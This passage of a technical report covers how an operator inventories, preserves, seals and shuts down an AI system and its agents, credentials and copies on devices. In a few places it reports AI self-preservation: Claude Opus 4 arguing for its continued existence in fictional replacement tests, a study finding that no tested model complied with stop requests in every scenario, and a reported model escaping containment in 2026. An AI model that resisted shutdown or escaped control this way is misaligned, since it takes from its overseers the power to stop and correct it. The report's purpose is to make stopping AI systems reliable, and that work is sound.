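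The estimate is also too low because some items are harder to find than others, and both teams find the easy ones. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) attributes underestimates to assumptions that real projects do not fully meet. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial.

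Poor matching causes the opposite error. If 8 of the 72 shared items have different names on the two lists and nobody notices, the overlap falls to 64 and the estimate rises to 169. Entries for things that don't exist also raise the estimate. When Takamatsu and colleagues compared a simple text search with a complete index, about 18% of the search's matches were false and the estimate was 1.22 times too high. The operator should therefore match files by hash and confirm that each one still exists before calculating the estimate.

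A further search using a different source, such as staff interviews, can test the estimate that the teams found 138 of 150 items, or 92%. If the estimate is right, about 92% of the items staff mention should already be on the combined list. If staff mention 40 items and only 30 are on the list, the total looks closer to 138 × 40 / 30 = 184, and the operator should keep searching. The method can't show what the missing items are, which matters because missing one copy of the weights would be much more serious than missing twelve old log files.

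### Evidence and legal holds

Some items on the list must be kept after the shutdown, at least for a time. Suppose one of the operator's booking agents cancelled 3,000 restaurant reservations overnight. Investigators would want to know whether the cause was the model, a hidden instruction on a web page, a false entry in the memory store, or someone using a stolen credential. They could not determine this from the weights alone, and would also need the agent's instructions, its session log, the memory store as it was that night, and the vault's record of which keys the agent used.

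Once the agent can do no more harm, responders should first copy GPU memory and caches, which will disappear soonest. The weights file can wait. Hashing each copy and recording everyone who handled it lets them show later that nobody altered the evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would make preserving weights and telemetry a legal duty.

Routine cleanup can destroy evidence that investigators may need after an incident. One specialist told IT Brew that offboarding an agent means cleaning up its artifacts almost as if it had never existed. Another advised deactivating the agent first and archiving its prompts, knowledge articles and guardrails in case the company needs it back. Archiving also keeps those records available to investigators.

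Lawsuits also create a duty to keep records. A legal hold suspends the deletion of records that may be relevant to a court case, and it can override both a user's deletion request and the operator's normal schedule. In 2025, a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other news publishers led to a court order requiring OpenAI to keep data it would otherwise have deleted.

In January the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs, the records of what its models produced. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) required the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even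 if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) calls the order to preserve user data an overreach that conflicted with the company's privacy promises. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of the developer service. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. The district judge upheld the order on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

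OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September, after 136 days. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of named web domains, wherever their users were. The agreement did not change the federal rule that lets courts penalise a party for losing electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit.

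A user in Chicago who deleted a chat on 1 June 2025 could reasonably have expected it to be gone by July, but OpenAI still had it in October. An operator in that position can claim only partial erasure, for example by saying, "By 30 May we had erased all user records except the session logs that a court has ordered us to keep, which we store separately."

The operator also needs a way to stop its deletion software. If a hold arrives when the oldest backup is 80 days old, the invented operator has ten days before that backup expires. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025), written by lawyers who advise employers, recommends building controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product. A company that could only pause deletion everywhere would have had to keep records that the revised order's European exception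 let it delete.

### Weights that a developer has promised to keep

A developer may also have promised not to destroy its models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise still stood in November 2026.

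Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when a better one exists, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. The third reason is safety, because in fictional tests Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and misbehaved when the scenario left no ethical way to avoid being replaced. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

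Keeping the weights helps researchers, since they can run the old model again. It helps users only if the company makes the model available. The effect on safety is less certain, because it depends on whether models behave differently when they know their weights will be kept, and Anthropic offers no test of that. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to deprecation and that retiring them anyway damages later models. The evidence includes models' statements about their own ending, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* warns that context can bias what a model says in its retirement interviews.

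Claude Opus 3 also shows how loosely companies use the word "retired". Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. This report would not count that even as a withdrawal. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number. Storing them is far cheaper, as the $3 a month for the invented model suggests.

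The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, pointed out that the commitment lasts only as long as Anthropic does, and suggested arranging for someone else to take over. The commitment also does not mention customers' fine-tuned variants, users' memories or the software around the model, so a preserved model might not behave as the product did. It has no exception for a model that proves too dangerous to keep, so Anthropic could not erase such a model without breaking the commitment.

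### Keeping, destroying or sealing

The main argument for keeping something is that deletion is final. If the operator later finds that it blamed the wrong model for the 3,000 cancellations, it can't examine weights it has destroyed. But a thief can copy a file that the operator keeps, and that can't be undone either. Keeping data also exposes the operator to legal demands that nobody could make if the data no longer existed. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) objects to the newspaper's demand for 20 million private conversations.

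These arguments favour different answers for different items. The operator should usually keep the weights of an ordinary retired model, which are cheap to store and useful to researchers. It should delete chats and user profiles unless a legal duty or an investigation requires otherwise, because keeping these records exposes the people in them and benefits those people little. The decision is hardest for a model that the operator shut down because it could, say, break into banks, since its weights are both the best evidence of what went wrong and the item most worth stealing.

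A middle course in that case is to encrypt the weights and divide the key among several people so that no one can open the file alone. A standard method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The operator picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7, but one point is not enough because infinitely many lines pass through it. Real systems use a much larger key and a form of arithmetic in which too few shares reveal nothing about the key. To require three people out of five, the operator uses a parabola instead of a line.

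The hypothetical operator could give the five shares to its head of security, its lawyer, an outside auditor, a university and a government agency. Two of them could lose their shares without locking everyone out. Because three of the five are outside the company, the archive could still be opened if the company went bankrupt, provided someone else had stored a copy of the encrypted file. The operator should test that three shares open the archive, then destroy the undivided key and every readable copy of the weights. It can publish a hash of the encrypted file so that anyone storing a copy can confirm it is intact without decrypting it. It should also write down who may ask for the archive to be opened, on what grounds, and when the holders will next decide whether to keep it.

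OpenAI said it stored the held chats separately and let only a small, audited legal and security team access them, solely to meet legal obligations. This protection was only partial because everyone on that team worked for OpenAI, so outsiders had to trust the company to follow its own rules. Splitting a key among independent holders reduces the need for that trust.

A complete inventory must come before sealing, because sealing protects only the weights inside the archive. That protection ends when the archive is opened, since anyone with access to the readable file could copy it. Investigators should therefore examine the weights on a machine with no network connection and wipe it afterwards. Until the holders destroy enough shares of the key to make it unrecoverable, the system is in retirement and the operator can't claim erasure.

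## Stopping running agents, delegated work and credentials

Once the operator has listed its system's parts and decided what to keep, it can begin to stop the agents. Checking whether each agent's software is busy is the simplest way to track progress, but the work may be unfinished even when every agent is idle. A message may still be in transit between two agents, and the agent that receives it will start work again.

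### Three idle agents and an undelivered message

Suppose the operator splits the restaurant booking among three agents. A planner takes the user's request, a searcher looks for tables, and a booker deals with restaurants. The planner asks the searcher for a table nearer the office and goes idle. The searcher finds one, messages the booker to reserve it, and goes idle too. That message waits in a busy queue for 40 seconds, during which the operator's monitoring software polls all three agents.

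| Agent | State when polled | Messages sent | Messages received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Idle | 1 | 0 |
| Searcher | Idle | 1 | 1 |
| Booker | Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 1 |

An operator that checked only the second column would announce that all work had stopped. Half a minute later, the second message would arrive and activate the booker, which would reserve a table.

Distributed computing, the study of programs that run on many machines and communicate by messages, has a definition of termination that avoids this mistake. A process is active while it is working and passive while it is idle. A passive process cannot send messages and becomes active again only when it receives one. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) gives the standard definition, that a computation has terminated when all its processes are passive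 and no message is in transit. In the example, all three processes were passive but one message was in transit, so the computation had not terminated.

Polling the queues as well as the agents would help only if the operator could see all of them at the same instant. Machines in three cloud regions answer at slightly different times, and their state changes between answers. Mattern (1987), in *Algorithms for distributed termination detection*, lists this lack of a global state or time among the main difficulties of detecting termination.

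### Counting messages

The totals in the table suggest a better test, which is to wait until the agents have received as many messages as they have sent. This would have worked here because the totals, two and one, differ. But totals that the monitor collects at different moments can match by accident.

Suppose the monitor visits the booker first and finds it idle, with no messages sent or received. Then the delayed message arrives. The booker reads it, messages the planner to ask how many guests there are, and continues making the reservation. The monitor next finds the searcher idle. By the time it reaches the planner, the planner has read the question and gone idle again. The monitor has found all three agents idle and counted two messages sent and two received, but the booker is still working.

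Separate counts for each pair of agents reveal the error:

| Messages | Sender's count | Receiver's count |
|---|---|---|
| Planner to searcher | 1 | 1 |
| Searcher to booker | 1 | 0 |
| Booker to planner | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

The simplest reliable way to detect that the agents have finished is to count messages separately for each sender and receiver. A monitor visits the agents in any order, records how many messages each has sent to and received from every other agent, and declares the work finished only when every sent count matches the corresponding received count. *Distributed termination detection* traces this method to a 1985 paper by Devendra Kumar. The method is practical for three agents, but a system of 1,000 agents has 999,000 pairs of counts to compare.

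Safra's method detects when the agents' work is over, using only one total and a colour. The agents pass a small record, called a token, around a fixed ring. Each agent keeps a count of the messages it has sent minus those it has received since it last had the token. It holds the token until it is idle, adds its count to the token's total, resets the count to zero and passes the token on. An agent that has received a message since its last turn is black, and it turns the token black before becoming white again. If the token returns to the first agent white and with a total of zero, the work is over. Otherwise the token goes round again, starting white.

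In the example, the planner starts the token with a total of 1, for the message it sent to the searcher. The booker adds 0 because the delayed message has not arrived yet. The searcher also adds 0 because it has sent one message and received one. Meanwhile, the booker becomes active and sends its question, which reaches the planner before the token does. The planner has received one message since its last turn, so it adds −1 and the total becomes 0. The counts match by accident, as before, but the token is black, so the planner does not announce the end. On the second round, the booker keeps the token until it has made the reservation, then turns it black because it has received a message. The third round ends with a white token and a total of 0, so the planner can announce the end.

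Fokkink and colleagues describe a faster version that marks agents only when a message might have overtaken the token, and that lets any agent announce the end. In this example, the booker would announce it on the second round. These methods are easy to get wrong. Fokkink and colleagues found that an earlier published improvement missed one case and could announce the end too soon. They also found a subtle bug in an earlier version of their own algorithm by running an automatic checker on it. An operator should therefore use a published method that someone has checked rather than write its own.

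### Answering every message

*Termination detection for diffusing computations* (Dijkstra and Scholten, 1980) avoids repeated rounds by requiring each agent to eventually return one signal for every message it receives. The agent counts the messages it has received but not yet returned a signal for (*C*), and the messages it has sent but not yet received a signal for (*D*). It also records the oldest message it still has to return a signal for, because that message activated it.

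The agent can answer its other messages at any time, so it may send a signal whenever *C* > 1. It must answer the oldest message last, when *C* = 1, and only after it has finished its own work and *D* = 0.

In the booking example, the operator's own software starts the work by messaging the planner. The planner messages the searcher, and the searcher messages the booker. When the monitor polls the agents, the searcher is idle but its *D* is 1, so it can't answer the planner. The planner is waiting for the searcher, so the operator correctly gets no answer from the planner.

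When the booker becomes active and sends its question to the planner, the planner has two unanswered messages and can answer the newer one immediately. The booker then makes the reservation and answers the searcher, and the searcher answers the planner. The planner answers the operator with a single signal once the work is over.

The signal cannot come too early. Each agent with unanswered messages is linked to the agent whose message woke it, and these links form a tree with the operator at its root. An agent can leave the tree only when no agents remain below it, so the planner must leave last.

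Dijkstra and Scholten also prove that the signal always arrives eventually. Once the work is over, agents send no new messages, and each signal reduces the number of unanswered messages. Signals could get stuck only among agents waiting for each other in a closed loop. The operator's first message can't be part of such a loop, because no agent sends messages back to the operator's software.

This method requires one extra signal per message, which matters in a system that exchanges millions of messages a second. For AI agents the overhead is negligible, because a signal takes a few bytes, while each step of an agent's work may take a large model several seconds. The method is probably the better choice for agents, since the operator does not have to poll them.

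However, neither method makes the work end. Dijkstra and Scholten's proof assumes that each process sends a finite number of messages, but two agents could keep asking each other for clarification indefinitely. Both methods also count only messages between participating agents, so an email from the restaurant the next morning can restart the booker long after the planner has sent its signal.

If an agent crashes, it never answers its messages, so Dijkstra and Scholten's signal never reaches the operator. Fokkink and colleagues solve this for Safra's method by keeping a separate count for each agent and discarding the counts of crashed ones. But their method needs a way to detect crashes without ever mistaking a slow agent for a crashed one. This is possible if message delays have a known limit, because an agent that stays silent beyond that limit must have crashed.

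Detecting that all processes have finished is harder when crashed processes can recover. *On Detecting Termination in the Crash-Recovery Model* (2007) works around an impossibility result by allowing the detector to report termination wrongly a finite number of times. Even this weaker version requires that no process keeps crashing and recovering forever. Hosted AI agents, including Anthropic's, are often built to resume after a crash, so the operator should turn off automatic restarts before relying on termination detection.

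### The order of a stop

A stop has six steps:

1. Refuse new work.
2. Disable schedules and triggers.
3. Advance the authority number, so that old permissions no longer work.
4. Cancel running jobs, or let them finish.
5. Revoke credentials.
6. End the instances.

The operator should first refuse new work, because otherwise the number of unfinished jobs may never reach zero. It should return an error to each new request instead of queuing it. In an incident that OpenAI wrote up, a protective mechanism had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models, but automated systems kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and temporarily took several inference engines out of service. A queue of agents' jobs could do more damage, since each job might send an email or spend money. The operator still has to let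 through messages between agents on jobs already under way, or those jobs can't finish.

Schedules and triggers come next, because they start work without anyone requesting it. Work that an agent has delegated, scheduled or launched may continue after the agent stops, and the agent's silence may trigger a new task (Lu, 2026, *Safe AI Evaluation*). Many cloud systems, for example, have a health check that starts a replacement when an instance stops responding. If the operator ended the instances before disabling this check, replacements would start within minutes.

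The third step deals with jobs the operator doesn't know about. Suppose every job carries the authority number that was current when it started, which is 7. When the operator raises the number to 8, the software through which agents reach outside services refuses any request that lacks the new number, including requests from jobs the inventory missed. A convenient place for this check is the point where Anthropic's design adds the real key to an outgoing request, since every request made with that key has to pass through it.

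Zhao and Zhao call this number an epoch and use it when moving an agent between machines. Their first step, "quiesce and fence", is to stop admitting new work, either let limited jobs finish or cancel them, and advance the epoch. In their tests, all 14 installations that had handed over their agent refused to run it afterwards. In another test, they killed a worker partway through a task and started a second worker. The software rejected a late reply meant for the first worker and recorded the task as complete only once. Zhao and Zhao did not test a crash during an action on an outside service.

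Zhao and Zhao deal with running jobs before advancing the number, which suits a planned move. In a shutdown, it is safer to advance the number first and then give the new one only to jobs the operator has decided to let finish. Otherwise, a forgotten job can keep acting while the operator waits for the others.

The operator should let a job finish if stopping it halfway would leave someone worse off, such as a user without a restaurant table. The scheduler should enforce a time limit on these jobs, because an agent can always find something else to check. The operator can cancel the other jobs, but it may not know whether their last actions took effect. If it cancels a job after a booking agent has requested a table but before the reply arrives, the table may or may not be reserved.

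Zhao and Zhao's software records each outside action, with a unique key, before attempting it, in case it is interrupted. Some services can then report whether they carried out the action. Others ignore a second request with the same key, so the software can safely send it again. If a service does neither, the software stops rather than risk a duplicate, and someone has to contact the business, such as a restaurant, to check.

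The operator revokes credentials after the jobs end because a job that is finishing still needs them. Revoking them matters even after the third step, since a copy that bypasses the operator's software won't check the authority number but still needs a working key. If each agent has its own key, the operator can revoke the keys of cancelled jobs immediately and keep only those the remaining jobs need.

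Ending the instances is the last step, because doing it earlier would abandon jobs halfway and could destroy the message counts that show whether the work is over. It would also leave schedules, queued messages and credentials in place for any process that starts later.

These steps deliberately do not require the model to agree to stop, because *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and found that none complied with stop requests in every scenario.

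This order suits a stop that can take an hour. If an agent is emptying bank accounts, the operator should revoke its credentials and end its instances immediately, even if that leaves work half done. The operator must still complete the other steps afterwards, because a schedule or a queued message could start the same task again.

### The longest time to a full stop

Revoking a permission means sending a message to whatever checks the permission, and a machine that has lost its network connection can't receive that message. It may still be able to act on other equipment in the same building. The operator can't tell from a lack of response whether the machine has crashed or is still working.

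A lease solves this problem because it is a permission that expires unless the holder renews it. To stop the system, the operator only has to stop granting renewals. A disconnected machine can't renew its lease, so it loses its permission without receiving any message. An expiring licence can work the same way on phones. The one-hour credentials of the invented deployment are also leases, and the operator can use their lifetime to calculate the longest time a stop can take.

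Suppose the operator stops renewing credentials at noon:

- One machine renewed its credential at the last moment and then lost contact with the operator. Its credential expires at 13:00.
- The clock that checks the credential is five minutes slow compared with the clock that issued it, so it accepts the credential until 13:05.
- Just before 13:05, the machine starts a 30-minute job. It has not heard that it should refuse new work. The job ends at 13:35.

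If *L* is the length of the lease, *E* the largest difference between the two clocks and *J* the longest job that may finish, the longest time to a full stop is:

*L* + *E* + *J* = 60 + 5 + 30 = 95 minutes

Machines that the operator can reach will stop by 12:30. But an operator that has to account for every machine can't say that all of them have stopped before 13:35, unless it has confirmed in some other way that the machines it can't reach are off.

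The calculation depends on three conditions. First, no person or automatic system, including any the operator forgot, renews a credential after noon. Second, no job can start another, since each further job could add 30 minutes. Third, the two clocks differ by at most five minutes. If each clock could be five minutes wrong in opposite directions, *E* would be 10 and the total would be 100 minutes.

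If services check the credential at every action, rather than only when a job starts, the last action on an outside service happens by 13:05. The machine could keep computing until 13:35, but it could no longer use those services.

The 95 minutes don't include the time it takes somebody to decide to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI announced in August for its training runs and evaluations. Automatic tools should alert the company's teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the teams must pause the run unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the invented operator used the same limits, up to 155 minutes could pass between detection and a full stop.

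An automatic stop failed at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, according to *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Leases protect against a stop command that never arrives, but they don't help if nobody gives the order, because an automatic system will keep renewing them. For its riskiest agents, an operator could require a person to approve renewals every few hours.

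### How long deleted keys keep working

Some credentials have no expiry time, so the operator can end them only by deleting them. Deletion can take longer to take effect than the operator expects. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) measured this delay for Google API keys, which let software use services such as Maps and Gemini. In each of ten trials, Leon's team at the security company Aikido created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until Google had accepted none for several minutes.

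Deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a range of nearly 8 to nearly 23. A deletion reaches Google's servers gradually, so a request could succeed or fail depending on which server received it. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. A single refused request is therefore poor evidence that a key has stopped working on every server.

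Other kinds of key stopped working much sooner. Google's service account keys took about 5 seconds, and a newer type of Gemini key took about a minute. Leon also cites earlier research that found a 4-second delay for keys on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Even that was long enough to create new credentials with a deleted key, and these would have survived its deletion. After revoking a key, an operator should therefore look for any credentials created with it in the minutes before it stopped working.

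Google at first declined to change the delay before a deleted API key stops working, calling it a known property of the system. On 22 May 2026 it reopened the report and gave it the highest priority, so the delay may now be shorter. Leon advises allowing 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect and watching for use of the key during that time.

The invented operator could apply this to an old API key that one of its agents uses. Allowing 30 minutes for the deletion and 30 for a last job gives an hour, less than the 95 minutes for the one-hour credentials. The hour is less certain, though, because the 30 minutes for deletion are only a margin over the longest of ten measurements, while the service enforces the expiry time behind the 95 minutes. Leon's team could not rule out that more frequent requests would have revealed a longer delay.

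Revoking a credential that will expire anyway is still worthwhile, because it may end access early. But some services accept any unexpired credential with a valid signature, without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked. With these services, the operator has to wait until the credential expires.

### The cost of shorter leases

Shorter leases let the operator stop agents faster, but agents have to renew them more often. Suppose the operator has 20,000 agents running and each renews its credential halfway through the lease. The last column shows how long the renewal service can be down before the first agents lose their permission, assuming all clocks agree.

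| Lease | Longest time to a full stop | Renewals per second | Outage before agents stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 95 minutes | 11 | 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 50 minutes | 44 | 7.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 40 minutes | 133 | 2.5 minutes |

The extra renewals add little load, since a database can easily handle 133 a second, but outages are a bigger problem. A 20-minute failure of the renewal service would not interrupt agents with one-hour leases, but with five-minute leases it would stop all 20,000, some of them halfway through a booking. Engineers under pressure to prevent this might add an emergency credential that never expires, and the operator would then lose the guarantee that the leases were meant to provide.

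Clock error also limits how short a lease can be. If the clock used to check a five-minute lease is five minutes fast, the lease has already expired when the agent first uses it. The operator can keep its own clocks within a fraction of a second of each other, but it does not control the clocks of the restaurant's booking service.

Shortening the lease from 60 minutes to 15 saves 45 minutes, but shortening it from 15 to 5 saves only another 10, because the 30-minute job now accounts for most of the delay. The operator would gain more by keeping the 15-minute lease and limiting jobs to 10 minutes, which would cut the longest time to a full stop to half an hour.

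## Reaching copies on devices, with customers and with users

Many copies of a system are on machines that the operator does not run. They include the models on 200,000 phones, files on customers' servers and histories that users have downloaded. The operator's control ranges from strong, for a work phone that accepts remote commands, to none, for weights it has published.

### Managed devices and pending commands

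A managed device is one that its owner, usually an employer, has enrolled with a central service that can send it commands. Suppose one of the invented operator's 40 customers, a hotel chain, has given its staff 5,000 managed phones that carry the 4 GB model. The operator can't erase these phones, but it can ask the hotel chain to. Apple's *Erase Device* describes a command that erases a device at once, even if it is locked, without warning the person using it.

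A remote wipe command has no effect until the device connects. According to Microsoft's *Troubleshooting device actions in Intune*, a wipe sent to an offline device through Intune, Microsoft's device management service, stays pending until the device's management certificate expires. Certificates last a year and renew automatically. Intune wipes the device if it connects before the certificate expires. After that, the device can no longer connect to Intune, and 180 days later it drops off the administrator's list.

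Suppose the hotel chain sends the wipe command on 1 March 2027 to a phone in a drawer, whose certificate renewed the day before. The certificate expires at the end of February 2028, and the phone disappears from the list in late August. An administrator who checked that September would see no pending wipes, although the phone would still hold the model. The chain should therefore save the list of all 5,000 phones on the first day and count confirmations against it.

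The status can also stay "pending" after a successful erase, because a device may start erasing itself before it reports back. In that case somebody has to find the phone and look at it. A milder command, "retire", leaves apps that the service did not install, and Microsoft warns that it does not revoke access tokens. An employee could sign back in to Office apps on a retired phone.

### A licence that expires on the phone

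Most of the 200,000 phones belong to their users, so no employer can wipe them. The operator can only send an app update that deletes the model. If 97% of the phones install the update within 30 days and the other 3% stay offline throughout, 6,000 phones will still have a working model on day 30.

A lease can stop the copies on these phones even if the operator can't reach them. The operator distributes the 4 GB file encrypted and sends each phone a licence containing the decryption key and an end date 14 days ahead. Phones renew their licences automatically while they are online. At noon on 1 March, the operator stops renewing them. The last copies to stop are on phones that renewed just before noon and then lost their connection. If the operator can trust the phones' clocks, all 6,000 copies have stopped by 15 March. The encrypted file remains on each phone until the app or the owner deletes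 it.

Phone makers already offer much of this. Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model* describes a system in which a small program in a protected part of the phone protects the keys, and only approved apps can use the model. A developer can post the encrypted file publicly, because nobody can read it without the key. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for running models on local machines, also ties the key to a single device. The device's secure hardware proves its identity, and the vendor replies with a decryption key that only that hardware can unlock, so the file and licence are useless if copied to another device. The design has not been trialled, and the paper's first author has applied for patents on several of its components.

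Neither system has an end date, and without one they help the operator little. When an app loads an encrypted model, Apple's Core ML software fetches the model's key and stores it on the device, according to a forum answer in Apple's *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*. If a stored key never expires, deleting the server's copy probably won't stop a phone that already has the key from running the model.

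Film rental companies have used end dates for years, so their licensing systems have had to deal with users who change the clock. Microsoft's *PlayReady Trusted Clocks* says that PlayReady, which enforces film licences, permits end dates only on devices with a tamper-resistant clock. Microsoft's *Best Practices for License Policies* recommends adding a start date, which makes it harder to turn the clock back. The options compare as follows for the invented operator's licence, which runs from 1 to 15 March.

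| Protection | What a user could still do |
|---|---|
| End date only | Keep the clock before 15 March and use the model indefinitely |
| Start and end dates | The same, but only by returning the clock to early March every two weeks |
| Anti-rollback clock, which checks that time has advanced | Perhaps slow time down by repeatedly setting the clock to just after the last check |
| Secure clock, set from a trusted server | Nothing, without breaking into the hardware |

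The operator has to choose these protections deliberately. Under the older rules in Microsoft's *Time Restrictions*, turning the clock back doesn't delete or disable a licence by default. They also let a device whose clock has lost its setting keep playing films for a set number of hours, counted from the last secure time it recorded. If users had set back the clocks on 1% of the 6,000 offline phones, 60 phones would still be running the model after day 14.

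An expired key also has no effect on weights that somebody has already copied in readable form. *TZ-LLM* (2025) points out that an encrypted model is still exposed in memory while it runs, and proposes running it inside the protected part of the phone's processor. *LoREnc* (2026), a method that encrypts part of a model's weights, does not cover leaked keys. According to Samsung, model data can also linger in a GPU's memory for some time after an app closes its session. Someone extracted Gemini Nano from a test version of Chrome and posted it with instructions for running it (Hugging Face's *Gemini Nano Extracted from Chrome Canary Version 128.0.6557.0*), and no Chrome update can remove that copy.

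Expiry can also affect people the operator never meant to stop. A geologist who spends a month without a connection would lose the model after two weeks. One remedy is to use two timers, one to block access and a longer one to delete the data. By default, the work apps covered by Microsoft's *App protection policy settings for Windows* block access after 12 hours offline but delete the data only after 90 days. Before Microsoft added a setting for disabled accounts, employers relied on this kind of deletion timer to remove data from the devices of people who had left. The invented operator could block the model after 14 days and delete it after 90, so that the geologist would only have to renew a licence, not download 4 GB again.

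### Models that return after deletion

A model can return to a device if the operator deletes the file but not the instruction that installed it. Android Authority reported that when Chrome users deleted the Gemini Nano file, Chrome downloaded it again at the next restart.

*Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, a post by Alexander Hanff on That Privacy Guy, gives the most detailed evidence of how the file arrives. Hanff created a new browser profile for an automated test, and no person typed or clicked in it. The Mac's own log of file changes showed Chrome creating a folder for the model the next day and moving the finished file into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Hanff did not test whether the file returns after being deleted, but relied on other people's reports that it does. Hanff attributes its return to Chrome keeping a separate record of the installation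 and starting the download again when Google's servers next list the profile as eligible.

People who deleted the model file by hand complained that Chrome downloaded it again. Google's documentation says that Chrome does not automatically download the model again after Chrome itself has purged it. Even after such a purge, an application that calls one of the browser's AI functions can trigger a new download. Adapters for the purged model stay for another 30 days.

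In February 2026 Google began rolling out a setting that lets users turn off and remove Chrome's on-device model. Once turned off, the model "will no longer download or update", Google told Android Authority (*Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy*, 2026). Employers can do the same for their staff through a company-wide policy.

The invented operator should work in the same order, first changing the app's settings on its server so that no phone requests the model, then sending the update that deletes the file. In the reverse order, phones could delete the 4 GB file and download it again the same day. The operator should also restart a sample of test phones a few days later and check them for the model, because a check made just after deletion would miss a model that returns later.

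### Devices that depend on a cloud service

Some devices contain no model of their own, so closing the servers stops all of them at once. Humane's AI Pin was a voice-controlled computer worn on clothing. In February 2025 Humane agreed to sell most of its assets to HP, and ten days after the announcement it disconnected the Pins from its servers. They could no longer make calls, send messages or answer questions, though owners could still check the battery level.

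Embodied sold Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children that relied on a language model in the cloud. In December 2024 the company told parents that a funding round had fallen through and that the robots would soon stop working. Some parents had to explain this to children who regarded the robot as a friend.

A device that depends on a server is ideal for an operator that wants to be certain it can stop the system. The operator can stop a Pin in a drawer without an update, licence or trusted clock, because the Pin can do almost nothing without the server. But owners lose a device they paid for if the company fails.

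The shutdown was less final for Moxie. Embodied released OpenMoxie, software that lets an owner run a replacement server on a home computer, and sent the robots an update that lets them connect to it. The replacement server uses another company's model to generate conversation, through an account the owner sets up. A robot that looks and sounds the same can therefore talk to a child again, although Embodied's own service is gone. Before describing such a device as dead, an operator should check whether anyone can connect it to another server.

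### Customers who hold the weights

Business customers who use a model on the operator's own servers lose access as soon as the operator refuses their requests. The operator doesn't need them to agree or do anything. The contract only determines whether the operator owes them notice or money.

Suppose 39 of the invented operator's 40 customers are in this position. The other, a hospital group, runs one of the 6 fine-tuned variants in its own data centre to keep patient records in the building. It has a complete 140 GB file, which will run whether or not the operator exists.

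An operator's contract with a hospital group can require the group to delete the model file within 30 days of notice, confirm the deletion in writing, admit an auditor and impose the same duties on its contractors. If the group refuses, the operator can sue, but the model keeps running until a court acts. If an employee gives a friend a copy, the contract does not bind the friend. If the group goes bankrupt, the operator may recover very little in damages.

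The hospital group's written confirmation is also weaker evidence than the operator's own deletion records, because the group may struggle to find every copy, as the operator did with its own inventory. For instance, the group's nightly backups may contain the file. The operator could accurately report, "The hospital group certified on 20 March that it had deleted its copy. We have not inspected its servers."

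The operator could instead deliver the weights encrypted, with a key that only the hospital's secure hardware can unlock and that expires every month. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes licences for shared office machines as well as personal ones, though these licences would need an expiry date added. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) objects that secure hardware protects only the environment in which a model runs, not the model file. It proposes building the restriction into the model so that it does not work properly without authorisation. This would help if a thief took the file from the hospital, but not if the hospital kept both the file and a permanent key.

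A hospital has good reason to refuse an expiring key. If the operator went bankrupt and nobody renewed the licence, a tool that doctors use every day would stop working at the end of the month. Customers who depend on a supplier's software often negotiate the right to keep using it if the supplier fails. The parties could compromise by giving an independent body the power to renew the licence when the operator cannot. That body would then have to take part in any shutdown, so the operator should list it in the inventory.

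### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up every means of control described above. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Moonshot can still close its own website and developer service and delete the files it posted, but this doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

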